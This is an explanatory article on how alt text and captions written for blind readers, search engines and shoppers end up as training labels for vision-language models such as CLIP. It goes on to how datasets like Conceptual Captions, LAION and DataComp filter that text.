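# Alt text and web captions as training labels: what vision-language models learn from text written for other purposes

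## What alt text and captions are for, and how they became training data

Vision-language models are AI systems that work with images and text together. Some find the photograph that best fits a phrase; others describe a photograph or answer questions about it. Developers train them largely on images paired with text found near them on web pages. In most public collections that text is alt text, which a page's author adds to the HTML for software to read aloud to blind visitors or display when the image fails to load. Page authors wrote it for those visitors, search engines or customers, not to label data, and it differs from a label in ways that depend on its intended purpose.

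Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a red jacket running along a wet path beside a river. A web editor writing for blind readers might describe it as "A woman in a red rain jacket runs along a riverside path". This text has to include whatever matters in the picture, though it can omit the runner's name if the article has just given it. A newspaper's photo editor might write the caption "Anna Keller trains in Basel on Tuesday, five days before the city marathon." Readers can already see the jacket and the wet path, so the editor adds facts they couldn't get from the picture. The shop that sells the jacket might title the same photograph "Women's Waterproof Running Jacket, Red, S–XL", which tells shoppers about the product and leaves out the runner, the path and the river. Someone whose job is to bring visitors to the shop may enter "running jacket women rain jacket waterproof jogging coat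 cheap sale". That text is written for a search engine's index, so it doesn't need to be grammatical and can leave out nearly everything specific to this picture.

Any of the four can end up in the image's alt attribute. A program that gathers training data from the web finds only the text there, with no sign of who wrote it or why.

### What the alt attribute is supposed to hold

In a web page's HTML, the code for an image gives the address of the image file and, in the alt attribute, a text. WHATWG, a working group of browser makers, sets out the rules for that text in its HTML specification, the *Living Standard* (2025). The general rule is that replacing every image on a page with its alt text should not change the page's meaning. The group suggests drafting alt text by imagining that you are reading the page to someone over the phone without mentioning that it has a picture. Whatever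 you say in place of the picture is a good first draft.

Alt text has to stand in for an image, while a caption supplements it, so authors should never put an image's caption, title or legend in the alt attribute. They also should not repeat what the prose beside the image already says. WHATWG calls alt text "a replacement for the image, not a description of the image". Its example is a passage of a story in which the reader stands in a field west of a house. "The house is white, with a boarded front door" is good alt text there because it reads on from the previous sentence. "A white house, with a boarded front door" gives the same visual facts but counts as wrong because it interrupts the story.

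The correct alt text is often empty. An author should leave the attribute blank for a decorative picture, an icon next to a word with the same meaning, a company's logo beside its name, or a flowchart that repeats the previous paragraph. If an image works as a link or button, the alt text should say what the link or button does. The *Images Tutorial*, accessibility guidance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), uses the example of a printer icon, whose alt text should describe the action of printing rather than the printer's appearance.

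The right alt text for an image depends on the page where it appears. W3C gives the example of a photograph of a bird, whose species and plumage may need only a brief mention on a website about parks but a fuller description on a website about birds. WHATWG's example is a news story about the president of an imaginary country. If the picture shows only the president's face, the author may leave the alt text empty, because readers of that story don't need to know the colour of the president's hair or skin. If a similar portrait has the caption "The President of Ruritania", the author should write alt text, and WHATWG's sample mentions a high forehead, a cheerful disposition and dark hair.

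Even if every web author followed the guidance exactly, that would not by itself turn alt text into a set of labels. Many images would have no alt text, including some informative ones, like the flowchart. Alt text for image links would name the link's function. The remaining alt texts would leave out whatever the neighbouring paragraph covered, which is harmless on the page but does a good deal of harm once a collector copies the image and its alt text without the paragraph. Real alt text falls well short of the guidance. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021) point out in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* that writing it has traditionally been manual, voluntary work for whoever uploads the image.

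### The search engine as a second reader

W3C lists search among the benefits of alt text, because search engines can use the words to index an image. Google tells site owners that alt text is the most important attribute for giving its search engine information about an image. It combines the alt text with computer vision and the rest of the page to work out what the image shows. Google advises site owners to write useful, information-rich alt text that uses keywords "appropriately" and fits the context of the page.

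For a picture of a puppy, the worst alt text is a string of keywords that starts with "puppy dog baby dog pup pups", lists half a dozen breeds and ends with dog food. Google warns that such text annoys users and may get the site treated as spam. "Puppy" is better, and "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch" is best. That description would also serve most blind readers well.

So the two sets of advice often agree, but they conflict when WHATWG calls for an empty alt attribute. A shop owner who leaves the attribute blank because the product's name already appears beside the photograph follows the HTML rules but gives up the field that Google values most for images. Institutions tend to tell authors to serve both purposes in one line. Washington State University's *Optimizing Images for SEO*, for example, tells them to describe the image clearly and concisely while including keywords related to the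 image and to the website's topic. Keywords for the website's topic may not describe anything in the picture.

### Descriptions and captions

The most useful distinction for sorting this material comes from Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Concadia*, a collection of Wikipedia images that have both alt text and a visible caption. A description, in their terms, is text meant to replace an image. A caption is text meant to appear next to an image that the reader can see, and to add to it. (Their "description" is thus what WHATWG calls a replacement; WHATWG uses "description" for text that merely lists what a picture looks like.)

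Their leading example is a photograph in Wikipedia's article on bananas. The alt text describes it as a grocery-store photo of several bunches of bananas, while the caption below it identifies Cavendish bananas as the main cultivars in world trade. Both are accurate, but a blind reader who heard only the caption would not learn that the picture shows fruit in a shop, and a sighted reader who got only the description would learn nothing they couldn't already see.

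Machine-learning researchers mostly ignore the difference. They call any text that accompanies an image a caption, and the task of producing one "image captioning". Kreiss and colleagues try to sort the field's datasets by purpose. They classify MS-COCO, for which paid workers described photographs shown out of context, as descriptions. They classify the text in collections of news photographs as captions. Conceptual Captions, a dataset of cleaned-up alt text, counts as descriptions despite its name, because alt text exists to replace images.

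That last placement is doubtful because it relies on the intended purpose of the HTML field, and the people who filled it in may have had a different purpose. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview, illustrates Conceptual Captions with two alt texts. One describes a Pakistani worker clearing the debris of a named hotel in Balakot on 7 November 2005, and the other describes Justin Timberlake performing at a named festival in Tennessee on a given day. These are press captions pasted into the alt attribute, which WHATWG tells authors never to do. A dataset of alt text is a mixture of descriptions, captions and search text, in proportions that cannot be determined from the name of the field.

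### What models do with the pairs

One of the two main ways models use the pairs is contrastive training, in which a model learns to match images with texts. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known contrastive model, CLIP, which OpenAI released that year. CLIP has two parts, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. In training, the system takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes a similarity between every image and every text in it. Training then adjusts both parts so that each image scores higher with its own text than with the others, and each text scores higher with its own image. The text doesn't have to describe the image completely, or even be a sentence. It has to distinguish its image from the rest of the batch, so if the batch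 contains only one picture of bananas, the word "bananas" is enough.

A generative model learns to write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It receives the image and the beginning of the text, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this for every token in the text. Given the newspaper's line about the runner, the model has to predict "Basel" and "Tuesday" as well as "trains", and it can only do so by guessing from the river and the buildings or by learning how newspapers usually write.

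Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the text beside an image, word by word in order. It learned to recognise the object categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that only predicted which words would occur. Switching from predicting words to matching whole texts with images made learning another four times more efficient. They attributed the difficulty of prediction to the variety of "descriptions, comments, and related text" that appears beside images, so the mixed purposes of web text were already a reason for choosing the contrastive method. They called matching a "potentially easier proxy task"; it is a proxy because the matching is only a means of teaching the model about images.

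### The harvest

Before 2018, image-text pairs usually came from paid annotators. MS-COCO has about 330,000 images, and building a much larger dataset this way would have cost a great deal. In 2018, Sharma and Soricut of Google announced an alternative, *Conceptual Captions*, a dataset of about 3.3 million pairs made by automatically extracting and filtering alt text from across the web. They wanted to improve accessibility. Only a small fraction of web images had alt text written by a person, and they hoped models could learn from those examples to supply the rest. At this point, the text and the model still served roughly the same purpose. Sharma and Soricut also noted that a method without human annotators can grow almost without limit, an advantage that would outlast the original motive.

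CLIP's developers used the same kind of material for a different purpose, to train a general ability to recognise things. Image classifiers of the time learned a fixed list of categories, often 1,000, and every new category needed new labels. Natural language covers far more, and the web has plenty of it for free. Later in 2021, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) presented ALIGN, a contrastive model from Google, in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*. They dropped most of the cleaning used for Conceptual Captions, wrote that they were trading quality for scale, and argued that enough scale makes up for the noise.

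OpenAI and Google kept those datasets to themselves. LAION, a non-profit group, built public ones from Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason for using alt text, which is that it sits in the same piece of code as the image's address. The page's author has therefore already paired the text with the image, whereas other text on the page might belong to any image or none. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, also started from Common Crawl, taking every non-empty alt text in its snapshots from 2014 to 2022. That gave them about 88 billion candidates, from which they made a pool of 12.8 billion pairs called CommonPool and a selected training set called DataComp-1B.

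| Dataset | Year | Image-text pairs | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | Cleaned alt text |
| CLIP's training set | 2021 | 400 million | Mostly titles and descriptions |
| ALIGN | 2021 | 1.8 billion | Alt text |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 414 million | Alt text |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion | Alt text |
| CommonPool | 2023 | 12.8 billion | Alt text |
| DataComp-1B | 2023 | 1.4 billion | Alt text |
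| WebLI-100B | 2025 | 100 billion | Alt text and page titles |

CLIP is a partial exception, as the table shows. Its text was usually a title joined to a description, using whatever was available about the image, according to a remark by one of the dataset's makers that Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) tracked down in *Multimodal datasets*. WebLI-100B, the collection behind *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), adds page titles, which concern the page more than any picture on it.

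Alt text is still used as training data. *MONET* (2026), a dataset for models that generate images, began with 2.9 billion image-text pairs, nearly all from older alt-text collections. The final dataset keeps 103.8 million of them, with new captions written by models. The older collections still determined which images were available.

### Noisy, incomplete and misspecified labels

The usual criticism of this text is that it is "noisy". The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls it "a weak and noisy form of supervision", and lists mismatched images, boilerplate and spam among the problems. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) describes web captions as "short, formulaic, and noisy". These descriptions combine several faults that need different remedies.

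A generative model that perfectly fits its training data of web images and their accompanying text learns p(t | x), how often web authors put each text t beside images like x. A contrastive model learns how much more often a text occurs with an image than it would by chance. More data and better fitting bring the model closer to what web authors write. Whether they also bring it closer to the text its developers would ideally want depends on how the two kinds of text differ.

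Errors in noisy labels follow no consistent pattern. For example, a fault in the shop's software might attach the running jacket's title to a photograph of a kettle. Most other kettle photographs will have correct text, and the wrong texts will differ from one another, so no single error becomes common enough to compete with the correct descriptions. More data can therefore correct for this kind of error, and ALIGN's reliance on scale makes sense here.

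An incomplete label is still true. "A woman runs beside a river" omits her red jacket, but text on another page may mention a red jacket and leave out the river. A model can learn about both from many partial texts, provided that people mention each property often enough and the model does not treat unmentioned properties as absent.

A training target is misspecified when its labels differ systematically from what the developers want, so fitting the labels better does not bring the model closer to that goal. Suppose developers want descriptions for blind readers but train on press photographs with press captions. The model will learn to produce names, places and dates, and will do so more fluently and more often as it improves. Training on another billion press captions will only strengthen the habit. Birhane and colleagues object to the claim that scale beats noise for much the same reason.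 That claim depends on correct captions elsewhere averaging out every mismatch between image and text, but averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction.

Whether a label is misspecified depends on what it is used for. For a picture agency that wants to find every photograph of Anna Keller in Basel, the newspaper's caption is an excellent label and the accessible description is a poor one. The same dataset can therefore be the wrong target for one model and adequate for another. A single dataset can also have all three faults at once.

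The hardest labels to classify fall between incomplete and misspecified. Suppose that people mention a banana's colour mainly when it is not yellow. This would be an example of reporting bias, the gap between what is true of an image and what people choose to say about it. Each text would be accurate but incomplete. Yet "green banana" would appear more often than "yellow banana" in a model's training data, and adding more text from people with the same habit would not correct the imbalance.

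## What the text attached to web images says

How noisy, incomplete or misspecified web image text is depends on what people put in the alt attribute. Most of the evidence comes from accessibility audits, which count the obstacles websites pose to blind visitors. These audits are large and recent, but an obstacle for a blind visitor is not always a fault in a training label. A model would learn something from some of the text that annoys screen reader users, and would learn the wrong thing from some of the text that passes every accessibility check.

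### Images with no text at all

WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation, surveys the home pages of the million most popular websites every year. Its software checks each page's HTML after the scripts have run. In 2025 it found 58.6 million images, 18.5% of which had no alt attribute. Blank alt attributes did not count as missing.

Among the images that did have alt text, the software flagged 11% as having questionable or repetitive text. Questionable text includes file names and words like "image", "graphic" and "blank". Text is repetitive if it matches the words next to the image or the alt text of a neighbouring image. The word "image" is useless both to a blind customer and as a training label. But if the shop that sells the running jacket prints the product title under its photograph and repeats it in the alt attribute, the customer has to listen to the title twice, while the repetition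 doesn't make the title a worse label. WebAIM does not report how the 11% divides between the two faults, so the figure cannot be read as a share of bad labels.

WebAIM originally published 13.4% for 2025 and later changed it to 11%. Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* gives 10.8% for 2026, which is 2.6 percentage points below the original 2025 figure but only about 0.2 points below the revised one.

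The share of images without an alt attribute fell to 16.2% in 2026, according to AccessiWay, an accessibility vendor. Over the same year, the average number of images on a home page rose from 58.6 to 66.6. That works out to about 11 images per page without the attribute in both years. Lancaster and Cutmore (2026) write in *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* that the absolute number continues to grow, but on these averages it stayed about the same. The share fell because site owners added more images that had the attribute, whether blank or filled in.

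In 2025, 44% of the images without alt text were links. Alt text for a link should name the link's function, so many of the missing texts would have described the picture poorly and been of little use for training a model.

### Blank attributes, file names and very short texts

HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), a chapter of its Web Almanac, draws on a wider sample, a monthly crawl of 17 million sites that includes secondary pages as well as home pages. It reports that 13–14% of images had no alt attribute and 30% had a blank one. Its share of missing attributes is lower than WebAIM's, but the two surveys visit different sites and use different software, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap.

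Only about 56% of images had any alt text to collect, and much of it was very short. Half of all images had either a blank attribute or a text of ten characters or fewer, the length of "red jacket". About 8.5% of alt texts ended in a file extension such as .jpg or .png, which HTTP Archive attributes to authoring tools that insert the file name when nobody enters any text.

Dataset builders who start from every non-empty alt text, as Gadre and colleagues did for CommonPool, thus lose more than two fifths of images before they apply any filter. Authors who follow the HTML rules leave the attribute blank for decorative images such as borders, which keeps some of the least useful images out of the pool. If an author instead lets the software fill in "border-top-3.png", the border enters the pool as an image-text pair.

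Neither survey samples the pages that training data comes from. Home pages are full of logos, banners and links to other parts of the site, while articles and individual products usually have their own pages. HTTP Archive's secondary pages bring its sample closer to Common Crawl, but CommonPool's snapshots are older, ending in 2022. According to WebAIM, the number of home pages with at least one image lacking alt text fell between 2019 and 2022 and has stayed about the same since. Much of the text in existing datasets therefore dates from a time when missing alt text was more common.

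It is also hard to tell from the surveys which kinds of site write better alt text. WebAIM breaks down errors by type of site, but its totals cover accessibility errors of every kind, and more than half of all the errors it finds are low-contrast text. Shopping sites do worst, with 71.2 errors per home page against 37.2 for government sites, though they could still have excellent alt text.

### English text on pages in other languages

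*Not All Visitors are Bilingual* (Bhuiyan, Zaki and colleagues, 2025) covers 10,000 popular websites in each of twelve languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, including Hindi, Bangla, Thai, Russian and Hebrew. At least half of a site's visible text had to be in the chosen language. The researchers visited every site through a connection inside the country concerned, since many sites serve foreign visitors a different version.

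On average, 17% of a site's images had no alt attribute and 25% had a blank one. On the median site, fewer than 2% of images lacked the attribute, so a minority of sites with very high rates accounts for most of the 17% average. The median alt text was two words long, but one contained 261,864 characters. Bhuiyan and colleagues think outliers like this arise when metadata, boilerplate or whole paragraphs end up in the attribute by mistake.

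| Sample | No alt attribute | Blank alt attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Popular home pages, 2025 | 18.5% | Not reported |
| Popular home pages, 2026 | 16.2% | Not reported |
| 17 million sites, 2025 | 13–14% | 30% |
| 120,000 sites in 12 languages, 2025 (average per site) | 17% | 25% |

Bhuiyan and colleagues discarded placeholders, file names and other uninformative strings from alt text and from hidden labels for buttons and form fields, then identified the language of what remained. In Bangladesh, 79% of it was English. The visible text on a Bangladeshi government portal for teachers is more than 98% Bangla, but only one of its 79 images with alt attributes has alt text in Bangla. In Greece and Thailand, about a third of the remaining texts mixed English with the local language. The researchers suggest that developers lack tools for translating these hidden texts, or do not know that anyone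 needs them in the local language.

A screen reader may mangle such text or switch languages in the middle of a page. The English text lets people collecting English image-text pairs, as LAION did for LAION-400M, include pictures from Bangla websites that would otherwise be out of reach. It also leaves far fewer Bangla pairs to collect than the amount of Bangla on the web would suggest. Because developers write much of this English for readers who use another language on the same page, it may well be shorter and more generic than the visible text around it, though the audit did not compare their content.

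### What an automated check can tell

All of these surveys rely on software that can detect whether an alt attribute exists and whether its contents match a pattern. Bhuiyan and colleagues built pages to test Lighthouse, Google's page checker. It failed an image with no alt attribute but passed one with a blank attribute and one with alt text in the wrong language. The researchers then wrote an extension that compares the language of the alt text with that of the page and ran it on 10,000 sites from Bangladesh and Thailand. Adding this check reduced the share of sites with an accessibility score above 90 out of 100 from 43% to 15.8%.

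A checker is right to accept blank alt attributes, because software that looks only at the HTML cannot tell a decorative image from a chart that readers need. It also cannot tell whether text fits the image. A check for missing attributes, file names and placeholder words would accept all four possible texts for the photograph of the runner, including the string of search keywords. It would also accept the jacket's title if a fault in the shop's software attached it to a photograph of a kettle.

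Kumar and Wang (2024), in *Uncovering the New Accessibility Crisis in Scholarly PDFs*, measured how much a pass can be worth. They took 19,997 academic papers published between 2014 and 2023, across 19 fields, and ran Adobe's accessibility checker on the PDF files. PDFs can hold alt text for figures much as web pages can. Only 1,691 papers, or 8.5%, passed the alt-text check. Kumar and Wang managed to extract the text from 1,536 of them, then read it and sorted the papers by hand:

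| What the alt text contained | Papers |
|---|---|
| A nondescript word such as "Image", "Figure" or "Logo" | 1,461 |
| The path or web address of the image file | 49 |
| A minimal description, such as "A close-up of a map" | 21 |
| A useful description of the figure | 5 |

Of the papers that passed and could be read, 95% had alt text with no information in it. About one paper in 4,000 from the whole sample had alt text that would help a blind reader. Of the six accessibility criteria Kumar and Wang tested, only alt text typically needs the author to write something. They think software probably generated the words "Image" and "Figure", which would explain how so many files pass the alt text check.

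The 95% figure should not be applied to the web. WebAIM's software checks for this kind of filler and flags only 11% of alt texts on home pages, including repetitive ones. Academic PDFs come from a few typesetting programs, and collections such as LAION and CommonPool take their alt text from HTML, not from PDFs. The gap between automated counts and counts made by reading the text does apply to the web. An automated check found alt text in 8.5% of papers, but reading the text reduced that share to almost zero.

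Checks like these can also influence what people write. HTTP Archive cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. A developer who needs a better accessibility score can get one by typing "photo" into every empty field, and Bhuiyan and colleagues suspect that developers wrote some of the very short texts they found for this reason. A European deadline for many websites and apps to meet accessibility standards passed in June 2025, and state and local government sites in the United States now have to meet similar standards. More images will probably get alt text as a result, but that increase would be weak evidence that the text describes the images.

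Some of the new text comes from models. HTTP Archive reports that many platforms now offer machine-written alt text, and that Drupal, a system for building websites, shows authors a suggestion they can edit. There is no standard way to tell whether a person or a program wrote a given text. Alt text collected from the web today therefore includes an unknown amount of model output, some of it from models that learned from earlier alt text.

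### What people think of alt text on Wikipedia

Counting useful descriptions takes human readers, and studies that use them are much smaller. *Characterizing Image Accessibility on Wikipedia across Languages* (Kreiss, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) combined a large count with a small reading test. It started from an August 2020 collection of Wikipedia images and their texts in 108 languages.

A Wikipedia image can have three texts: a general description from Wikimedia's image library, a caption under the picture in the article, and alt text. About 90% of the images in the collection had a description, and about half had a caption. In the average language, about 10% had alt text; the share was 11% in English, 20% in German and 25% in French. These figures overstate how common alt text is, since the collection includes only images that have at least one of the three texts. Earlier work on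 English Wikipedia had put the share with alt text at about 6%.

More than 40% of the English Wikipedia articles that the community has marked as its best have no alt text on any image. Laziness alone does not explain this, because Wikipedia's volunteer editors write captions for half of their pictures. Kreiss and colleagues point out that browsers do not normally display alt text. A sighted editor may therefore never notice that it is missing, but would notice a missing caption at once.

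The researchers also counted how often alt texts were repeated, reasoning that text written for one particular picture will usually be unique. In most languages, about 80% of alt texts were unique. The share was about 65% in German and French, and below 10% in Polish, Chechen and Slovenian. They traced the German repetition to image galleries, whose template copies each picture's caption into its alt attribute. A gallery image therefore has alt text even if the German editor wrote only a caption.

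This finding is a problem for Kreiss's earlier scheme, which counted alt text as description. In the German galleries, a program copies editors' captions into the alt text field, which is meant for descriptions. This copying partly explains why coverage in German is almost double that in English.

For the reading test, the team recruited 100 sighted people online and showed each of them four alt texts from a set of 30 from English Wikipedia, each with its image and the surrounding article. Participants rated the texts on a five-point scale. About half of the texts averaged below 3, and raters consistently judged only two to be good. With a sample of 30, the true share averaging below 3 could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Good texts are probably a minority on English Wikipedia, because if half were good, a sample of 30 would be extremely unlikely to contain only two.

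Longer texts tended to get better ratings, but the team found no minimum length that separated good from bad. People also didn't always dislike alt text that repeated the article. This makes it hard to clean up alt text with simple rules. For example, deleting every text under five words would remove "Town hall", but also some short descriptions that readers find adequate.

The ratings measure how well a text serves a reader of that article, which is not quite what a model's developer needs to know. Raters may give a text a low rating because it omits something that matters to the article, even if it correctly names what the picture shows. But a text that is uninformative to someone who has the whole article is unlikely to be a better label once a collector has discarded the article.

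### Repeated captions in a training set

Training sets contain only a selection of what is on the web, and audits of their text are rarer than audits of websites. One useful count comes from *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether image models and language models come to organise the world in the same way. Duplicates would have distorted the measurements, so the researchers first had to find and remove them.

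Researchers drew 20 million image-text pairs at random from LAION-400M. They reduced each image to a 64-bit fingerprint and treated two images as duplicates if their fingerprints differed by no more than two bits. Removing the duplicates left 17.9 million pairs. Among these, 400,890 captions occurred more than once, and together they accounted for just over a million pairs, or 5.8%. The most frequent caption was "Patent Drawing", which appeared 10,027 times, followed by "Throw Pillow", which appeared 3,246 times.

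LAION's builders had already used a CLIP model to remove pairs whose image and text did not seem to match. These two captions survived because they are presumably true of most of the pictures, but they are nearly useless for telling one picture from another. Koepke and colleagues had already removed duplicate images, so the 3,246 throw pillow pictures are all different. None of their differences appear in the text, which makes the caption an incomplete training label rather than a noisy one.

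The effect on a contrastive model can be worked out roughly. In a CLIP-sized batch of 32,768 pairs drawn at random from this sample, the expected number of images with the caption "Patent Drawing" is

32,768 × 10,027 / 17,941,016 ≈ 18.

The model has to pick each image's own caption over 17 identical ones. Identical captions always receive identical scores, so it can give the right caption a probability of at most 1 in 18. It can learn from such pairs that the images are patent drawings, but not whether a drawing shows a bicycle or a corkscrew. A generative model can fit the same pairs well by learning to write "Patent Drawing" and stop.

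In the sample, 94% of the captions were unique, so exact repetition affects a small part of LAION. But this count underestimates repetition. The method treats "Throw Pillow" and "Blue Throw Pillow" as different captions, even though the extra word adds little. The sample is also only about a twentieth of the dataset. Many captions that occur once among its 20 million pairs will occur again among the other 390 million or so, so the share of repeated captions in the full dataset must be higher. Counting identical strings also misses other faults, such as captions that only copy words printed in the picture, or the sexual and racist descriptions of people that Birhane and colleagues found.

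Koepke and colleagues ran the same count on English Wikipedia and found almost the same rate, with repeated captions accounting for 5.2% of the pairs. The most common were "coat of arms" and "Town hall". The likely reason differs from the one for throw pillows. A reader who sees "Town hall" under a photograph in an article about a particular town knows which town hall it is, but the caption becomes vague when a collector separates it from the article. Shops and encyclopedias both write short captions that depend on the rest of the page.

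The same image can also appear with several captions. In the Wikipedia data, before any deduplication, 24.6% of images had more than one caption, while 7.1% of captions belonged to more than one image. Editors reuse a photograph in several articles, with different text each time. This is mostly useful for training, since each new article may mention something about the picture that the others left out.

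## How filtering decides which image texts models see

Dataset builders throw away most of the alt text they collect. Fewer than one candidate in a thousand made it into Conceptual Captions, and about 12% made it into LAION-5B. Depending on the filter, the same web pages can yield a collection of plain sentences or product titles.

### Conceptual Captions: filtering and rewriting

Sharma and Soricut started with over 5 billion images from about a billion English web pages. Their first filter used only the image. It kept JPEG files more than 400 pixels on each side, with the longer side no more than twice the shorter, and dropped pornography. This removed over 65% of the candidates.

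The second filter checked only the text, and just 3% of candidates passed. A text needed a noun, a preposition and a determiner (a word like "a" or "the"). It had to start with a capital letter and could not have too many nouns, capitals or repeated words. Every word had to appear at least five times in English Wikipedia. These rules tested whether a text looked like ordinary English prose. They removed search keywords and hashtags, but also "Ferrari dice", which is short and may well be accurate.

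The third filter compared each image with its text. An image classifier gave each image between 5 and 20 labels, and the filter kept a pair if at least one word of the text matched a label. It rejected about 60% of pairs, including one whose alt text was "The meaning of life". The other words in a text it kept could still be wrong.

Only 0.2% of the original candidates were left, and most of them contained proper names. Sharma and Soricut trained a captioning model on such text. Given a photograph of the singer Jimmy Barnes at the Sydney Entertainment Centre, it wrote that Justin Bieber was performing at the Billboard Music Awards. The model had learned the form of a press caption but could not identify the performer or the event.

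To remedy this, they replaced names with general words. Software looked up each name in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, and substituted a category. It also deleted dates, most locations and numbers. A caption about Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart at a film premiere in Deauville became "actors attend the premiere at festival". The press caption about the Pakistani worker in Balakot became "a worker helps to clear the debris".

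Removing details from captions, or replacing names with general terms, is an attempt to turn the captions into descriptions. It works for details that nobody could see in the picture, such as the date or the name of a hotel. But it cannot add what a press photographer left out, such as a worker's clothes or tools. Some of the replacement terms also describe things that aren't visible, since a face doesn't show that someone is an actor. And some deletions remove visible facts. For example, the caption "Two sculptures by artist Duncan McKellar" lost the number of sculptures along with the artist's name.

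The rewriting left about a fifth of the texts too short or garbled to keep. A last step dropped every text that mentioned a concept with 100 or fewer occurrences. Google AI's *Creating Conceptual Captions* lists "baguette", "bridle" and "funnel" among the dropped concepts. In a sample of about 4,000 finished captions, most raters called 90.3% good, but they judged whether the text suited the image, not whether it was complete.

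*Conceptual 12M* (2021) describes a larger dataset of 12.4 million pairs, built with looser rules. Its developers kept the names of brands and places and replaced only people's names, for privacy. They estimated that 76.6% of the texts fit their images well, but this is only roughly comparable with the original's 90.3% because they rated just 100 examples and used a different scale. The word "jellyfish" appears 2,901 times, up from 456 in the original, and "pokemon" appears 8,615 times, up from 1. A model trained on the larger set ranked the correct photograph first for 42.5% of text queries, against 35.4% for one trained on the original. This shows that extra data can outweigh some loss of cleanliness, but not that keeping names helps, because the larger set also had almost four times as many pairs.

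### The CLIP-score filter

LAION replaced most of these rules with a single number. For an image x and a text t, the CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's two lists of numbers, f(x) and g(t):

s(x, t) = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

The filter keeps a pair if its score reaches a threshold and drops it otherwise.

| Dataset or filter | Rule | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Score of at least 0.3 | Not reported |
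| LAION-5B | At least 0.28 for English, 0.26 for other texts | About 12% |
| DataComp's CLIP-score filter | Highest-scoring 30% of CommonPool | 30% |
| DataComp-1B | Highest-scoring 30%, if the image also resembles ImageNet pictures | About 11% |

Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (*LAION-400M*, 2021) chose a minimum CLIP similarity score of 0.3 by looking at examples. Gadre and colleagues instead trained models on different fractions of CommonPool and found that keeping about the top-scoring 30% worked best. Scores from different CLIP models aren't directly comparable. The top 30% of CommonPool begins at 0.281 with a smaller CLIP model and at 0.243 with a larger one.

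The rule doesn't require the text to be a sentence. Gadre and colleagues show a random sample of pairs that passed, and none of the texts is a sentence about a picture. One is a long list of keywords about sacred geometry, another is a file name followed by a web address, and most of the others are product names, such as "Porsche Cayman S" and "Tripod Delphin TPX3 Silver". They are still better than the texts in the unfiltered pool, where a photograph of a bicycle came with the text "IMG_2187.jpg".

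### Balancing texts by concept

OpenAI assembled CLIP's own training data differently, by searching for texts that matched any of about 500,000 queries and taking at most 20,000 pairs for each, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. Xu and colleagues later reconstructed this method in the MetaCLIP project.

*SynthCLIP* (2024), which borrows the method, breaks it into two steps. Software first finds which concepts from a list appear in each text and counts them. It then samples the texts so that those with rare concepts are more likely to stay. *MicroCLIP* (2026), which adapts the method to microscope images, gives the probability of keeping a match with concept e as

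p(e) = min(1, τ / n(e))

where n(e) is the number of candidates that match the concept and τ is a cap. With a cap of 20,000, a concept with 5,000 matches keeps all of them, while one with 2 million keeps 1%. Common concepts stay more common than the rarest ones, but by much less than before.

Gadre and colleagues used an object detector to balance a training set so that each type of object had the same number of images, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 17.6% to 3.8%. They suspect the cause was repetition, because rare objects could reach their quota only if the same image-text pairs appeared many times, and training then treated copies of one pair as mismatches. MetaCLIP's balancing rule thins out common concepts without repeating rare ones.

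*MetaCLIP 2: A Worldwide Scaling Recipe* (Chuang et al., 2025) extends the concept list and the balancing to languages other than English.

Unlike the other two methods, MetaCLIP's balancing never compares the text with the image. If an error paired the running jacket's title with a photograph of a kettle, the mismatched pair would be as likely to stay in the dataset as a correct one.

### Four texts for one photograph

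The four texts for the photograph of the runner show how the pipelines differ. The outcomes below are inferred from the rules; nobody ran these texts through the software.

| Text | Conceptual Captions | CLIP score | MetaCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A woman in a red rain jacket runs along a riverside path" | Keep | Probably keep | Low chance |
| "Women's Waterproof Running Jacket, Red, S–XL" | Drop | Probably keep | Low chance |
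| "running jacket women rain jacket waterproof jogging coat cheap sale" | Drop | May keep | Low, but somewhat higher |
| "Anna Keller trains in Basel on Tuesday, five days before the city marathon." | Keep if a label matches, then rewrite | Doubtful | Best chance |

Conceptual Captions keeps the plain description because it is a normal phrase and shares words like "jacket" with the image's likely labels. The product title and the keywords both fail because they have no determiner or preposition. The news caption passes the grammar tests but also needs a word that matches one of the image's labels, perhaps "marathon". If it has one, the pipeline would rewrite it as something like "athlete trains before the city marathon", which drops the name, place and date but keeps the marathon, even though the marathon is not in the picture.

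The first two texts should get fairly high CLIP scores, since both name things in the photograph. The keyword string also names things in the photograph, and no rule penalises its grammar. Much of the news caption refers to things the photograph doesn't show. A famous runner's name might raise the caption's score if CLIP's training data paired it with many pictures of that runner, but Anna Keller's name would not.

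Suppose that in MetaCLIP's data, "jacket" and the other everyday words each match 4 million texts and "Basel" matches 40,000. With a cap of 20,000 texts, a match on an everyday word gives a text a 0.5% chance of being kept, while a match on "Basel" gives it a 50% chance. A text that matches several concepts gets a chance from each, so eight everyday matches would give the keyword string about a 4% chance (1 − 0.995⁸ ≈ 0.04). The rule that helps rare concepts therefore also gives a small advantage to people who stuff their alt text with keywords.

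### A model trained on web text selects web text

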